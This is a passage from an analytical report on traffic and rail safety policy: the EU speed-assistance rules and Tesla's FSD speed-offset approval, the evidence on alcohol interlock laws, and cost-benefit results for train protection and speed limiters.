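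Part of the reported plan already exists, because speed control that cuts engine power has been one of the four permitted designs since 2021. The new part would be removing the override and the off switch. Article 6 of the regulation requires both, so the Commission could not drop them by rewriting the technical rules. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change.

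The timetable also looks implausible. The Commission proposed the present regulation in May 2018, and ISA became compulsory on every new car in July 2024, a little over six years later. If a new proposal followed the 2027 evaluation and moved at the same pace, it would reach all new cars in 2033 at the earliest. A 2030 date could refer to a proposal, or to new models only, but drafters should treat a binding European ISA as a suggested possibility, not a settled plan.

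### Tesla and the driver who asks the car to speed

European governments were arguing about a car that will exceed the speed limit at the driver's request, while the press was discussing cars that would prevent speeding. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave provisional approval to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, without having to hold the wheel. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Several other countries chose to recognise the Dutch approval.

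In June, Claims Journal (2026) described the two functions in dispute. "Speed Offset" let the driver choose a speed above the legal limit, and "Contextual Max Speed" adjusted the car's speed to surrounding traffic. The offset could reach 50%, allowing 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. Estonia approved the system despite concern about speeding, reasoning that the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. GoAuto (2026) quoted a spokesperson who understood that Sweden's representative would vote for EU-wide approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function, although the agency that votes for Sweden was still assessing its position. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject both functions.

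Estonia's argument has some merit, since ISA also leaves the choice of speed to the driver. But to exceed the limit with ISA, a driver has to keep pressing the accelerator, usually despite a warning or against some resistance, and easing off ends the override. With an offset, the driver chooses once and the car then exceeds one limit after another, including limits the driver may not have noticed. The driver is still responsible on paper but mostly no longer takes the action that should go with that responsibility.

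Germany took a middle position. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that its transport ministry agreed in the autumn to accept up to 10% over the limit, because small excesses can sometimes smooth the flow of traffic. The finding on spread of speeds partly supports this, since a car that keeps strictly to the limit among faster cars adds to the spread, but it also supports slowing everybody down. Even 10% over the limit adds 21% to the energy of a crash, although 50% over would add 125%.

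Tesla then made concessions, requesting changes that RDW approved in November, including a 10% cap, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) added that the offset would return to zero at each start and that other speed functions would be off by default. The reset follows the same logic as Article 6, since a driver who wants to depart from the limit has to ask again on every journey. Tesla also renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving.

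Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* on 2 December that twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, but that, according to a Commission letter, everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary. The member states may vote on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

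Tesla is seeking an exemption through a procedure for technology that does not fully meet existing rules, in this case the UN regulation on driver assistance. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that outside groups have no formal say in the committee that votes on the exemption, and that if it passes, the Commission must immediately start adapting the general rules to match. Other manufacturers could then use the concession Tesla negotiated, although every car that used it would still have to carry ISA.

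## Judging whether alcohol interlock laws saved lives

An alcohol interlock has no override or off switch, so it should be easier to judge than intelligent speed assistance. American states have required interlocks for some drink-drivers since the 1990s, which has given researchers plenty of time to study the results. They have measured both whether drivers with an interlock drive drunk less often and whether states that pass interlock laws have fewer road deaths. These results can differ because a device can work very well on the people who have it and still barely change a state's death toll if few people have it.

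Campaigners like to cite a third number, the count of blocked starts, but it can't be used to answer either question. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) reports that interlocks have blocked nearly 5.7 million attempts to start a car at or above 0.08% BAC since 2006, including over 335,000 in 2025. There is no sound way to convert this count into lives saved, because most drunk trips end without a crash and a blocked driver can sometimes find another car.

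### While the device is in the car

The best single test took place in Maryland in the 1990s. Kenneth Beck and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,400 repeat offenders, whom a medical board had recommended for a new licence, to two groups. One group had to drive with an interlock for a year. The other got the usual terms of a ban on drinking before driving and regular meetings with a probation officer. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*, 17 of the 698 people in the interlock group (2.4%) reoffended, against 46 of the 689 in the other group (6.7%), a reduction of 64%.

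Most other studies report a similar or larger number. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, which summarises evidence for American public health officials, puts the median fall in re-arrests at 67% across 13 studies. This is the source of the common claim that interlocks cut re-offending by two thirds.

Nearly all of those studies have a selection problem. The Maryland researchers assigned interlocks at random, but elsewhere offenders, or sometimes judges, decided who got one. Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011) noted in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, the review behind the 67%, that generally fewer than one in ten eligible offenders joined a programme. Those who did tended to be older and better paid. Someone who pays for the device and has it serviced every month may already have decided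 to stop driving drunk, with or without it. In some places, though, drivers with interlocks had worse records than the rest, which can bias the results the other way.

Elder and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking the bias was small. The randomised trial found about the same effect as the other studies, and the same drivers reoffended at much higher rates once the interlocks were removed. The rise in reoffending is good evidence that interlocks work, but weaker evidence of how well, since a group of unusually careful drivers would also reoffend somewhat more without them.

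In California, the measured effect of interlocks depended on which offenders were counted. In 2016 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles evaluated a pilot programme in four counties that required an interlock after every drink-driving conviction. It found no fall in new convictions when it compared everyone under the order with similar offenders elsewhere, but a large fall when it compared only those who obeyed. The data are not enough to determine whether too few people obeyed for the benefit to show in the whole group, or whether those who obeyed would have avoided another conviction anyway.

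*Preventing Driving Under the Influence (DUI)* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem Tov, 2026) deals with this better by using the end of the same pilot. In January 2019 a state law replaced the old rules throughout California and required interlocks for repeat offenders and for anyone whose drunk driving had injured somebody. That was stricter than before in 54 counties and looser in the four pilot counties, where first offenders no longer had to install one. Installation rose in the first group and fell in the second, a relative change of about 25 percentage points. Which rules applied to drivers did not depend on how careful they were, so a matching change in re-offending is probably due to the devices.

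Hedin and colleagues estimate that installing an interlock cut the chance of a new drink-driving arrest by 17%, of an alcohol-related crash by 25%, and of an alcohol-related crash with injuries by 17%. These effects are real but far smaller than two thirds. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because a first offender in the pilot needed the device for only five months and the researchers followed people for longer. Drivers whom a law pushes into installing an interlock may also respond less than volunteers do. The pandemic disrupted the courts in the middle of the study period too, but in both groups of counties.

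### After the device comes out

Drivers in the Leeds trial of speed assistance went back to their old speeds once the system was off, and most drink-drivers similarly return to their old behaviour once the interlock is removed. In the older comparisons that Elder and colleagues reviewed, re-arrest rates after removal were typically only 7% below those of drivers who had never had an interlock, and in several programmes they were higher.

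In Maryland, among drivers who had not reoffended in the first year, 3.5% of the interlock group reoffended in the second, against 2.6% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Over the two years, 5.9% of the interlock group reoffended, against 9.1% of the rest. For every 1,000 drivers, the interlock group had 43 fewer reoffenders after one year and 32 fewer after two. The device seems to have postponed some offences and prevented most of the others for good, without drivers learning much from it.

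In a few programmes, the effect has lasted after the device was removed. *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers* (Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues, 2010) reports a second randomised trial in Maryland, with 1,927 drivers and a two-year restriction. The restriction cut alcohol-related violations by about a third while it was in force and by about a quarter in the two years afterwards. This is the strongest evidence that an effect can outlast the device, because drivers were assigned to groups at random.

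The best-known exception outside the United States is the Dutch programme, which from 2011 required at least two years with an interlock, along with feedback on the driver's breath tests and some teaching. Blom, in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Alcohol Ignition Interlock Program* (February 2026), found hardly any re-offending while the device was in the car. Re-offending was about ten times as common among offenders who chose a five-year suspension instead. After the programme, participants reoffended less than half as often as comparable offenders who had received only criminal penalties. ETSC's *Dutch study confirms effectiveness of alcohol interlock programmes* (2020) reported an earlier government study in which 4% of participants were reconvicted within two years, against 8% of a control group. In that study, an education course without an interlock had a much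 smaller effect (7% against 9%).

The ten-to-one figure has the selection problem because offenders chose their own group. The long-term comparison is more careful, but offenders weren't randomly assigned in it either. Blom also found no significant benefit for people who first came into contact with the justice system before they were 16, who are presumably among the drivers a government worries about most. The programme ended before anyone had properly evaluated it. The reasons were legal, mainly that it was disproportionate and could punish people twice for one offence.

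Treatment may explain much of these lasting effects. ETSC's *Study confirms importance of coupling interlock programmes with rehabilitation courses* (2016) reports that Florida drivers who had also taken an alcohol treatment programme reoffended 32% less often in the one to four years after the interlock was removed than those who had only had the interlock. In a Swedish programme built around treatment, none of the 171 participants were re-arrested while the interlocks were in place. However, that figure leaves out people expelled for not keeping to their treatment plan, who were probably the most likely to reoffend.

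### More legal driving, more ordinary crashes

Interlocks usually replace some or all of a licence suspension, so offenders who would otherwise have driven less are back on the road, and arrest figures do not capture the added crash risk. In Québec, first offenders with interlocks had about 3.6 times as many crashes of all kinds as those with suspended licences, and repeat offenders had about twice as many. For single-vehicle crashes at night, which researchers use as a stand-in for drunk-driving crashes, first offenders with interlocks did no worse and repeat offenders had about half as many, though the numbers were too small to be sure. In California, drivers with interlocks had 84% more crashes than the comparison group but about as many as ordinary drivers.

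An interlock would look worse for safety than a suspension that everybody obeyed, but many suspended drivers keep driving. Replacing suspensions with interlocks should lead to fewer drunk crashes and somewhat more sober ones, and an evaluation should count both.

### What the state laws did

Three teams have tried to measure the laws' effect on fatal crashes nationwide. All three used the federal census of fatal crashes and looked at what happened as states adopted interlock laws at different times.

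Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe (2016) compared 18 states that had come to require interlocks for every drink-driving conviction with the 32 that had not. They measured how the death rate changed in each state after its law and subtracted the change over the same years in states without one, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes. Emma McGinty and colleagues (2017) used data going back to 1982 and separated laws that cover every offender from those that cover some offenders or leave the choice to a judge, as Medical Xpress' *Ignition interlock laws reduce alcohol-involved fatal crashes* (2017) reports. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021; first version 2018) compared the number of impaired drivers in fatal crashes with the number of drivers in fatal crashes where nobody was impaired,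 in the same state and quarter.

| Study | Years | What it counted | Compared with | Effect of all-offender laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Wiebe | 1999–2013 | Deaths per 100,000 people in crashes where any driver had drunk anything | States without such a law, many of which had weaker ones | 15% fewer |
| McGinty and colleagues | 1982–2013 | Fatal crashes with a driver at 0.08% or more, per licensed driver | Rates before the law, adjusted for national trends and other safety laws | 7% fewer |
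| Teoh and colleagues, 2018 version | 2001–2014 | Drivers at 0.08% or more in fatal crashes | No interlock requirement | 16% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 version | 2001–2019 | Drivers at 0.08% or more in fatal crashes | No interlock requirement | 26% fewer |

The 16% and 26% estimates come from the same paper before and after peer review, though people often quote them as two findings that confirm each other. IIHS staff led the study, and IIHS's *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives* (2018) carries a later note that the paper was substantially revised and gained several years of data. The note does not separate the effects of these two changes. Since the same team moved from 16% to 26% with the same data source, the choices in the model must matter a great deal.

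The estimates differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. Teoh and colleagues compared all-offender laws with no law at all. Many of Kaufman and Wiebe's control states already required interlocks for repeat offenders, so their 15% is mostly the gain from replacing a weaker law with a stronger one. In Teoh's 2021 results, a state that moves from a repeat-offender law to an all-offender law drops from 91% of the no-law level to 74%, a fall of about 19%. A state that already covers repeat offenders and those with very high alcohol readings drops from 80% to 74%, a fall of about 7.5%. Kaufman and Wiebe's 15% lies between these two figures.

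McGinty's estimate is probably too low for a different reason. Her team adjusted for the national rate of drunk fatal crashes to remove trends unrelated to interlocks. But as Teoh and colleagues point out, the interlock laws would themselves have lowered the national rate as more states passed them, so the adjustment would have removed some of their effect. Teoh's team avoided this problem by using drivers in sober crashes as the control group, but that has another flaw. Safer cars and the amount of traffic affect both sober and impaired drivers' crashes, while better policing of drink-driving and changing attitudes to it affect only impaired drivers' crashes. If a state tightened its policing at about the time it passed an interlock law, the comparison would wrongly attribute the effect of the policing to the interlocks.

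None of the estimates is as precise as a single percentage suggests. Kaufman and Wiebe's uncertainty range is 0.1 to 1.5 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, or about 2% to 27%, which includes every other figure in the table. *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths*, an early conference version of the study, also checked deaths in crashes without alcohol and found that the laws had no significant effect on them, as one would hope. But many drivers in fatal crashes never take an alcohol test, and the official data fill the gaps with estimates. When Kaufman and Wiebe looked only at ten states with test results for at least half of drivers, they found no significant difference between crash deaths with and without alcohol. This may only mean that ten states were too small a sample.

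### Repeat offenders or everybody

The evidence for how the laws rank is stronger than the evidence for the size of their effects. In Teoh's 2021 results, the number of impaired drivers in fatal crashes was 9% lower under laws covering only repeat offenders, 20% lower under laws that also covered first offenders with high alcohol readings, and 26% lower under laws covering all offenders. The 2018 version had smaller reductions in the same order (3%, 8% and 16%), and the 3% was not statistically significant. McGinty's team also found that laws covering all offenders had a much larger effect than laws covering only some.

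One reason is that wider laws reach more drivers. Around 2010, American police arrested about 1.4 million people a year for drink-driving, including 400,000 to 500,000 repeat offenders. A law limited to repeat offenders therefore leaves out roughly two thirds of the people it could cover. First offenders are also riskier than the name suggests. In Maryland, drivers with one earlier violation committed new ones at about seven times the rate of drivers with none. Still, extending a law from repeat and high-reading offenders to all offenders is the smallest of the three steps, and a state that already covers high readings shouldn't expect to gain 26%.

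The number of states with an all-offender law depends on the definition. Hedin and colleagues count 31 and the District of Columbia. *All-Offender Ignition Interlock Laws* (2025), from the American motoring organisation AAA, lists 34 and the District, but only 12 of those states and the District fully meet AAA's recommendation that offenders must install an interlock to drive or to regain a full licence. Teoh and colleagues grouped stricter laws with those that let offenders wait out the suspension instead of installing an interlock, so their 26% estimate averages the effects of both.

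### From a percentage to deaths

In 2016, 8,853 people died in American crashes involving an impaired driver of a car or other passenger vehicle. All-offender laws in every state would have saved fewer than 26% of them (about 2,300 people), because half the states already had such a law and most of the others had a weaker one. The gain has to be calculated for the states that would change, taking into account the law, if any, that each already had. Teoh's counts for 2016, which leave out California, make this possible.

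| Law in 2016 | Impaired drivers in fatal crashes | Fall if the state covered all offenders | Fewer drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 415 | 26% | 108 |
| Repeat offenders | 1,450 | 19% | 271 |
| Repeat and high-reading offenders | 2,045 | 7.5% | 153 |
| All offenders | 3,680 | None | 0 |

That makes about 530 fewer drivers out of 7,590, or 7%. A 7% reduction in 8,853 deaths would save about 620 lives a year. IIHS estimates 714, and California probably accounts for most of the gap. Before peer review, IIHS had estimated 543.

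The states without an all-offender law had about 52% of the impaired drivers, so roughly 4,560 of the deaths. Kaufman and Wiebe's estimate of a 15% reduction in deaths would mean about 680 lives saved in those states, and McGinty's 7% would mean about 320. In June, AAA (2026) still put the number of lives that could be saved at 716. More states have passed all-offender laws since 2016, which leaves fewer lives for new laws to save, but drunk-driving deaths have also risen, to over 12,400 in 2023 according to *Driving Change* (2025).

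### The device or the threat of it

A rough calculation casts doubt on an effect this large. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that 35% to 40% of drinking drivers who die in crashes have an earlier drink-driving offence. If 40 of 100 drunk drivers in fatal crashes had an earlier offence, half of those 40 had installed an interlock, and the device stopped two thirds of those 20, it would have prevented about 13 of the 100 crashes. But that assumes the device stays in the car for life. In the programmes that Elder and colleagues reviewed, first offenders typically had it for seven and a half months and repeat offenders for a year and a half. Even if it covered a fifth of the years in which a past offender might crash, it would prevent fewer than 3 of the 100 crashes.

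Hedin and colleagues' results support a similar conclusion. A rise of 25 percentage points in installation, multiplied by a 25% cut in alcohol-related crashes for each person who installs, gives about 6% fewer such crashes among everyone arrested. Since most drunk drivers in fatal crashes have no earlier offence, the devices alone can explain a few per cent, but not 26%, and probably not 15%.

The rest of any reduction in deaths would have to come from people who have never had an interlock and avoid driving drunk because they don't want one. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Deterrent Effect of Ignition Interlock Devices* describes a study in which Robert Zeithammer and colleagues asked 583 American adults who drank at least weekly whether they would drive drunk under various penalties. A year with an interlock deterred them about as much as an extra $2,200 in fines or ten more days in jail. These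 were hypothetical choices by sober people shown the penalties on a screen, and real drinkers may not know their state's penalty. In Nova Scotia, alcohol-related charges and crashes fell in the whole population after its interlock programme began, which is some evidence of deterrence on real roads.

California's pilot is evidence against the idea that interlock laws deter drink-driving. The pilot counties, which held about a third of the state's people, made interlocks compulsory after a first conviction, which should have deterred drivers. Installations rose sharply, but the rate of drink-driving convictions did not fall relative to the other counties, for first offences or later ones. Convictions depend on policing as well as on drinking, so this isn't conclusive, but it is the most direct test of deterrence run in the United States.

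The overall fall in impaired driving also limits how large an effect interlock laws could plausibly have had. In Teoh's data, there were 35 impaired drivers for every 100 drivers in sober fatal crashes in 2001 and 28 in 2019, a fall of 21%. If the 2021 estimates are right, the spread of interlock laws over those years should alone have cut the ratio by about 15%, leaving less than a third of the improvement to policing, changing attitudes and everything else. That's possible, but a legislator who needs a planning figure for an all-offender law would do better to assume something nearer 7% than 26%.

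## Comparing forecast and result for train protection and speed limiters

Convicted drivers usually pay for their own interlocks, at around three dollars a day, so legislators seldom have to ask what each life saved costs. Full train protection costs billions, and officials in Britain and the United States weighed that cost against the deaths and damage the system should prevent. It looked like very poor value in both countries, but after more people had died in collisions, the law in each required some form of automatic braking.

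### Cost per death avoided

Other accidents help explain why the Clapham inquiry recommended full train protection. In March 1989, before the inquiry reported, drivers passed red signals at Purley and Bellgrove within two days of each other, and seven people died. British Rail reported in 1994 that fitting train protection across the whole network would cost about £14 million for each death avoided, several times what it would normally spend to prevent a death.

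Estimates of train protection's value for money depend heavily on the years counted. From 1989 to 1998, train drivers in Britain who passed red signals caused at least six fatal collisions, which killed 24 people, or 2.4 a year. The Ladbroke Grove crash killed 31 more in 1999, raising the average to 5 a year. Repeating the calculation after that crash would have made train protection look about twice as good value as the year before, though the system had not changed.

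In the United States, the FRA repeatedly found that the safety benefits of positive train control were too small to justify the investment. Its *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004) cited reports from 1994 and 1999 that had reached this conclusion, and estimated that the fuller of two designs would cost $2.0 billion to $3.7 billion to install and would cut the cost of rail accidents by $40 million to $96 million a year. A contractor thought the system could also speed up freight, save shippers up to $2.5 billion a year and take lorries off the roads, but the railroads disputed this and the FRA did not endorse it. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) concluded that the simpler systems most railroads went on to install would bring them little or no business benefit.

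When the FRA wrote the rules for PTC in 2010, it estimated costs of $13.2 billion over 20 years and safety benefits of $674 million, a ratio of about twenty to one. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some of the data were up to ten years old and did not trust the exact figures, but it agreed that costs probably exceeded benefits. *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney, 2016), a critique from a free-market research centre, reports that the FRA expected PTC to prevent 80% of the relevant accidents and save about $65 million a year, while maintenance alone would cost $816 million a year. About 41% of the benefit came from a handful of "headline" accidents, whose costs the FRA had added to its database separately.

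The FRA's totals are in dollars, so calculating the cost per life saved requires a separate count of deaths. NTSB (2021) lists 154 accidents it investigated that PTC could have prevented, from a collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969 to one at Carey, Ohio, in 2019, but gives no total death toll. When the count stood at 150, board member Jennifer Homendy put the toll at 303 deaths and 6,800 injuries, according to FreightWaves. That is about six deaths a year, or 121 over 20 years. If PTC prevents 80% of them, it saves 97 lives, and $13.2 billion divided by 97 is about $136 million per life. The US Department of Transportation at the time valued preventing a death at about $6 million.

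The result depends on the period chosen. Sumwalt (2018), then the NTSB's chairman, told Congress that 22 preventable accidents had killed 29 people since the PTC law passed in October 2008. That count excludes the Chatsworth collision, which killed 25 people five weeks before the law passed.

| Deaths counted | Deaths a year | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|
| FRA estimate for 1987–1997 | 7 | $118 million |
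| NTSB investigations, 1969–2019 | 6.1 | $136 million |
| NTSB investigations, October 2008 to September 2018 | 2.9 | $284 million |
| The same decade with Chatsworth added | 5.4 | $153 million |

All four rows use the FRA's cost forecast and its 80% assumption. Deducting the value of the other things PTC protects, such as track, locomotives and cargo, makes almost no difference, because the full $674 million is only 5% of the cost. Injuries matter more, because the NTSB's accidents injured about 22 people for each one they killed. If ten injuries count as much as one death, which is generous because many were minor, the $136 million falls to about $42 million, still seven times the government's value.

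The true cost was probably higher than forecast. In 2010 the FRA thought that buying and installing the equipment would most likely cost $5.5 billion. *Safer Railroading* (Lewis and Kenton, 2021), a study from a transport think tank, estimates that the railroads spent about $14 billion.

The NTSB's count of deaths that PTC could have prevented also includes some that cheaper equipment might have prevented. Railway Age's *PTC's 50th Anniversary?*, a scathing column on the NTSB's half-century tally, gave more credit to the people who had installed automatic signals and speed control instead of waiting for PTC. The Congressional Research Service similarly found that railroads had not made full use of decades-old signalling technology in two of the worst crashes, at Chatsworth and in the Bronx in 2013. In the Bronx, a commuter train took a 30 mph curve at 82 mph and four passengers died.

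### Why Congress required it anyway

On 12 September 2008 the driver of a Los Angeles commuter train missed a red signal at Chatsworth, apparently because he was texting, and hit a freight train head-on. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) reports 25 deaths and 102 injuries. Thirty-four days after the crash, the president signed the law requiring positive train control (PTC).

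Congress was already considering the idea. In January 2005 a freight train at Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch that a crew had left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. A tank car leaked chlorine, nine people died and 5,400 had to leave their homes. Committees in both houses had endorsed rail safety bills by March 2008, and Chatsworth sped up the law's passage.

Ellig and Horney read the six hearings between 2005 and 2007 that touched on the costs or benefits of PTC. Only one witness, from the FRA, mentioned the agency's 2004 study, and nobody compared PTC with other ways of preventing the same accidents. But Congress did have the essential numbers. The Senate committee reported in March 2008 that PTC could prevent about seven deaths a year and that railroads expected it to cost $6 billion to $8 billion. Over 20 years that comes to between $43 million and $57 million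 per death avoided, even assuming no maintenance costs and a system that never fails.

The best defence of the mandate is that an average of past accidents leaves out disasters that have not happened yet. Graniteville is a small town, and the same leak in the middle of a city could have killed far more people. At $6 million a life, PTC would have to prevent about 2,200 deaths in 20 years to justify its $13.2 billion cost. It would prevent about 100 in ordinary accidents, so the rest would have to come from preventing a disaster, such as one that would kill 21,000 people and had roughly a one-in-ten chance of happening in that time. That chance seems too high, though the FRA's method could not have ruled it out.

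The money could also have been spent elsewhere. In the ten years to February 2016, 7,695 people died in rail accidents in the United States, and only 75 of them were passengers. About 95% of those killed were trespassers or people at level crossings, whom PTC in its required form does not protect. The FRA had warned the NTSB in 1998 that if train control made passenger services too expensive, railroads would cut them, and some passengers would move to the roads, where they are more likely to be killed.

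### Results on the railways

Britain has the clearest result, although it installed the cheaper system, TPWS. For more than 20 years after railways finished fitting it at the end of 2003, no passenger or driver died in a collision caused by a train passing a red signal. That record arguably ended in October 2024 at Talerddig in Wales, where a train slid past its stopping point on slippery rails and hit another, and a passenger died. The line had full ETCS supervision, which can apply the brakes but cannot make the wheels grip.

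This is unlikely to be luck. There were at least seven such fatal collisions in the 11 years to 1999, including Ladbroke Grove, and the same rate would have produced about 13 by October 2024. At that rate, the chance of having none is about two in a million. Even if better driver training and better-placed signals had cut the rate by two thirds without TPWS, the chance would still be only about 1%.

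Other evidence does not depend on fatal crashes. British drivers passed about 600 signals at red each year in the late 1990s and now pass about 300. The industry's safety body, RSSB, scores each incident by how close the train came to a place where it could have hit something, and it estimates that the total risk has fallen by about 90% since 2001. Risk fell further than the number of incidents because TPWS mostly acts after a driver makes a mistake, stopping the train before it reaches danger. The 90% is a modelled figure and covers every improvement since 2001, not only TPWS. Before installation, engineers expected TPWS to prevent roughly 70% of the deaths that full protection would, so it appears to have done at least as well as forecast.

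TPWS was also better value, at roughly half a billion pounds, or £20 million a year if the equipment lasts 25 years. If it prevents 90% of the deaths, it costs about £4 million per life saved at the 1989–1999 death rate and £9 million at the rate before Ladbroke Grove. Maintenance would raise both figures. Britain got most of the benefit by putting the equipment where a mistake was most likely to kill people.

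American results are much harder to interpret. Between the passing of the law and the end of 2020, there were four fatal passenger-train crashes that PTC should have prevented, in the Bronx, Philadelphia, South Carolina and near DuPont in Washington State. Three were overspeed derailments, which killed 15 passengers in about four years. From 2021 to 2025, there seem to have been no fatal passenger-train crashes of the kinds PTC should prevent on lines where it was working. But at the earlier rate of one crash every three years, five years without a crash would happen by luck about one time in five. The record would have to stay clean until early 2030 for that probability to fall to 5%.

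PTC has not ended collisions between freight trains. In March 2024 a Norfolk Southern train ran into the back of a stopped train in eastern Pennsylvania, and a third train then hit the wreckage. The train that hit the stopped one was moving at restricted speed, at which the driver, not PTC, judges when to stop.

The railroads' statistics do not isolate the effect of PTC either. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* reports that accidents due to human error fell by 19.7% in a year. PTC was running on the required lines in both years, so it cannot explain the change. In *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress*, Rush and Moscoso (2026), who work for the same association, credit PTC with reducing the most catastrophic accidents but give no figure. They emphasize a 31% fall in the train accident rate since 2005, but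 that rate mostly counts accidents that PTC does not address. The Congressional Research Service expected PTC to prevent less than 2% of the roughly 2,000 collisions and derailments each year, most of which happen in rail yards. Even if PTC had prevented every accident it was meant to stop, the national total would have changed by less than it usually does from one year to the next.

Collisions were also falling long before PTC. According to *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation* (2021), main-line collisions fell by 91% between 1975 and 2018, or about 5.5% a year. If that trend had continued, collisions would have fallen by about a third between 2018 and 2025 even without PTC. Little of the earlier fall can be due to PTC, which by mid-2018 was running on two thirds of the freight mileage that needed it but only 2% of the passenger mileage.

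This weakens the case for PTC less than it seems to, because most collisions are minor and the ones that kill many people need not follow the same trend. The decade that began with Chatsworth had 5.4 preventable deaths a year, not much below the 7 a year from 1987 to 1997. But fatal crashes are so few that one more or one fewer can reverse the comparison.

According to FRA's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), railroads must now report how often PTC intervened and probably prevented an accident. This measure is more useful because it does not depend on a disaster happening, but it has the same flaw as the interlock makers' count of blocked starts, since some of the train drivers would have braked in time anyway. A better test would have been to record how often trains passed stop signals or entered curves too fast, using the same method before and after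 installation, as Britain did for signals. Anyone drafting a mandate to prevent a rare disaster should start that count several years before the device is introduced.

### Forecasting deaths from speed

Road deaths are common enough for researchers to measure ISA's effect on them directly, but ISA is still too new, so forecasts start from its effect on speed. Most use the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed by studying changes in speed limits. If average speed on a road changes from *v*₁ to *v*₂, the model predicts that the number of crashes will be multiplied by (*v*₂/*v*₁) raised to a power. The power is about 2 for all injury crashes, 3 for those with serious or fatal injuries, and 4 for fatal crashes.

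The powers come from data, but the pattern makes physical sense because crash energy rises with the square of speed and a faster driver has less time to avoid the crash. If traffic slows by 4%, fatal crashes fall by about 15% (0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85) and injury crashes by about 8%. Later work by the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik found a lower power for fatal crashes in towns, about 2.6, which would make the fall in fatal crashes there 10% rather than 15%.

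In 2005, Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate used relationships of this kind to forecast the effects of ISA in Britain. They estimated that a binding system that held every vehicle to the posted limit would prevent 20% of injury crashes and 37% of fatal ones. If the system also lowered the limit in bad weather or heavy traffic, it would prevent 59% of fatal crashes. They put the benefits at between 8 and 15 times the cost, roughly the reverse of the ratio for PTC. Campaigners for the European rule later claimed that a system drivers can override would typically reduce collisions by 30% and deaths by 20%.

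Forecasts based on average speed can also understate the benefit. Suppose 80 of 100 drivers on a 50 km/h street drive at 48 km/h and the other 20 at 60 km/h. A system that holds the 20 to the limit lowers average speed from 50.4 to 48.4 km/h, or 4%, and the power model predicts 15% fewer fatal crashes. If the fourth power is applied to each driver separately, the predicted reduction is 20%, because the fastest drivers account for a disproportionate share of the risk.

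But the Leeds trial found that those drivers are also the most likely to override the system or turn it off. If half of the 20 do so, average speed falls by only 2% and the forecast halves. The European figures therefore depend mostly on how many fast drivers leave the system on, which nobody knew when the rule passed.

### Measured effects of speed limiters

In 2022 New York City began fitting municipal vehicles with a version of ISA that holds the vehicle near the local limit rather than only warning the driver. A button lets the driver go faster for a few seconds. In the first 50 vehicles, hard braking fell by about a third. A later federal evaluation of around 300 vehicles found that the time drivers spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%.

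That is a large effect, and the city employees, unlike the drivers in the Leeds trial, did not volunteer. But they drive their employer's vehicles and a manager can read the records, so they have more reason than private motorists to leave the system alone. The fleet is also too small to show an effect on deaths. At the national rate of about one death per 80 million miles, 300 vehicles that each cover 8,000 miles a year would be involved in a fatal crash about once every 33 years.

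No published study seems to compare crash rates for European cars with and without compulsory intelligent speed assistance. Such a comparison will be hard to do well because the cars that have it are newer and must also carry automatic emergency braking and other safety equipment, so a fall in crashes could be due to any of these.

Ontario has required heavy trucks to carry a limiter set at no more than 105 km/h since 2009. The province's own evaluation found that collisions in which a speeding truck driver was at fault fell by 73%. That figure covers only the small group of crashes that police blamed on a truck driver's speeding, though people often quote it as if it covered all truck crashes. The power model rules out that reading, because truck speeds would have had to fall by more than a quarter to reduce fatal crashes by 73%. Part of the fall may also come from how police classify crashes,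 since on a road with a limit of 100 km/h they are less likely to list speed as the cause when the truck could do no more than 105. The law also took effect in a recession, when less freight was moving.

Two other estimates look more realistic. A 2012 study for the US truck safety regulator covered about 138,000 trucks in 20 fleets and found that trucks with limiters had roughly half the rate of crashes that a limiter could affect. But the companies had chosen to fit the limiters and may have been more careful in other ways. An evaluation of the European directive for the Commission estimated that limiters had cut fatal motorway crashes involving heavy goods vehicles by about 9%. The power model predicts the same reduction if lorries slowed by a little over 2% on average, which is plausible for a device that affects only the fastest lorries.

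### Side effects

Safety devices can also cause harm by distracting people, making them careless or provoking them to take other risks. For *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study* (2021), Hooey, Marfise and colleagues interviewed 40 American train crew members who had reported a close call involving PTC to a confidential scheme run by NASA. Thirty had found the system distracting at least once in the past three months, and 19 of them blamed its audible alerts. Twenty-seven had found the display confusing. Still, 35 of the 40 thought the warnings directed their attention usefully.

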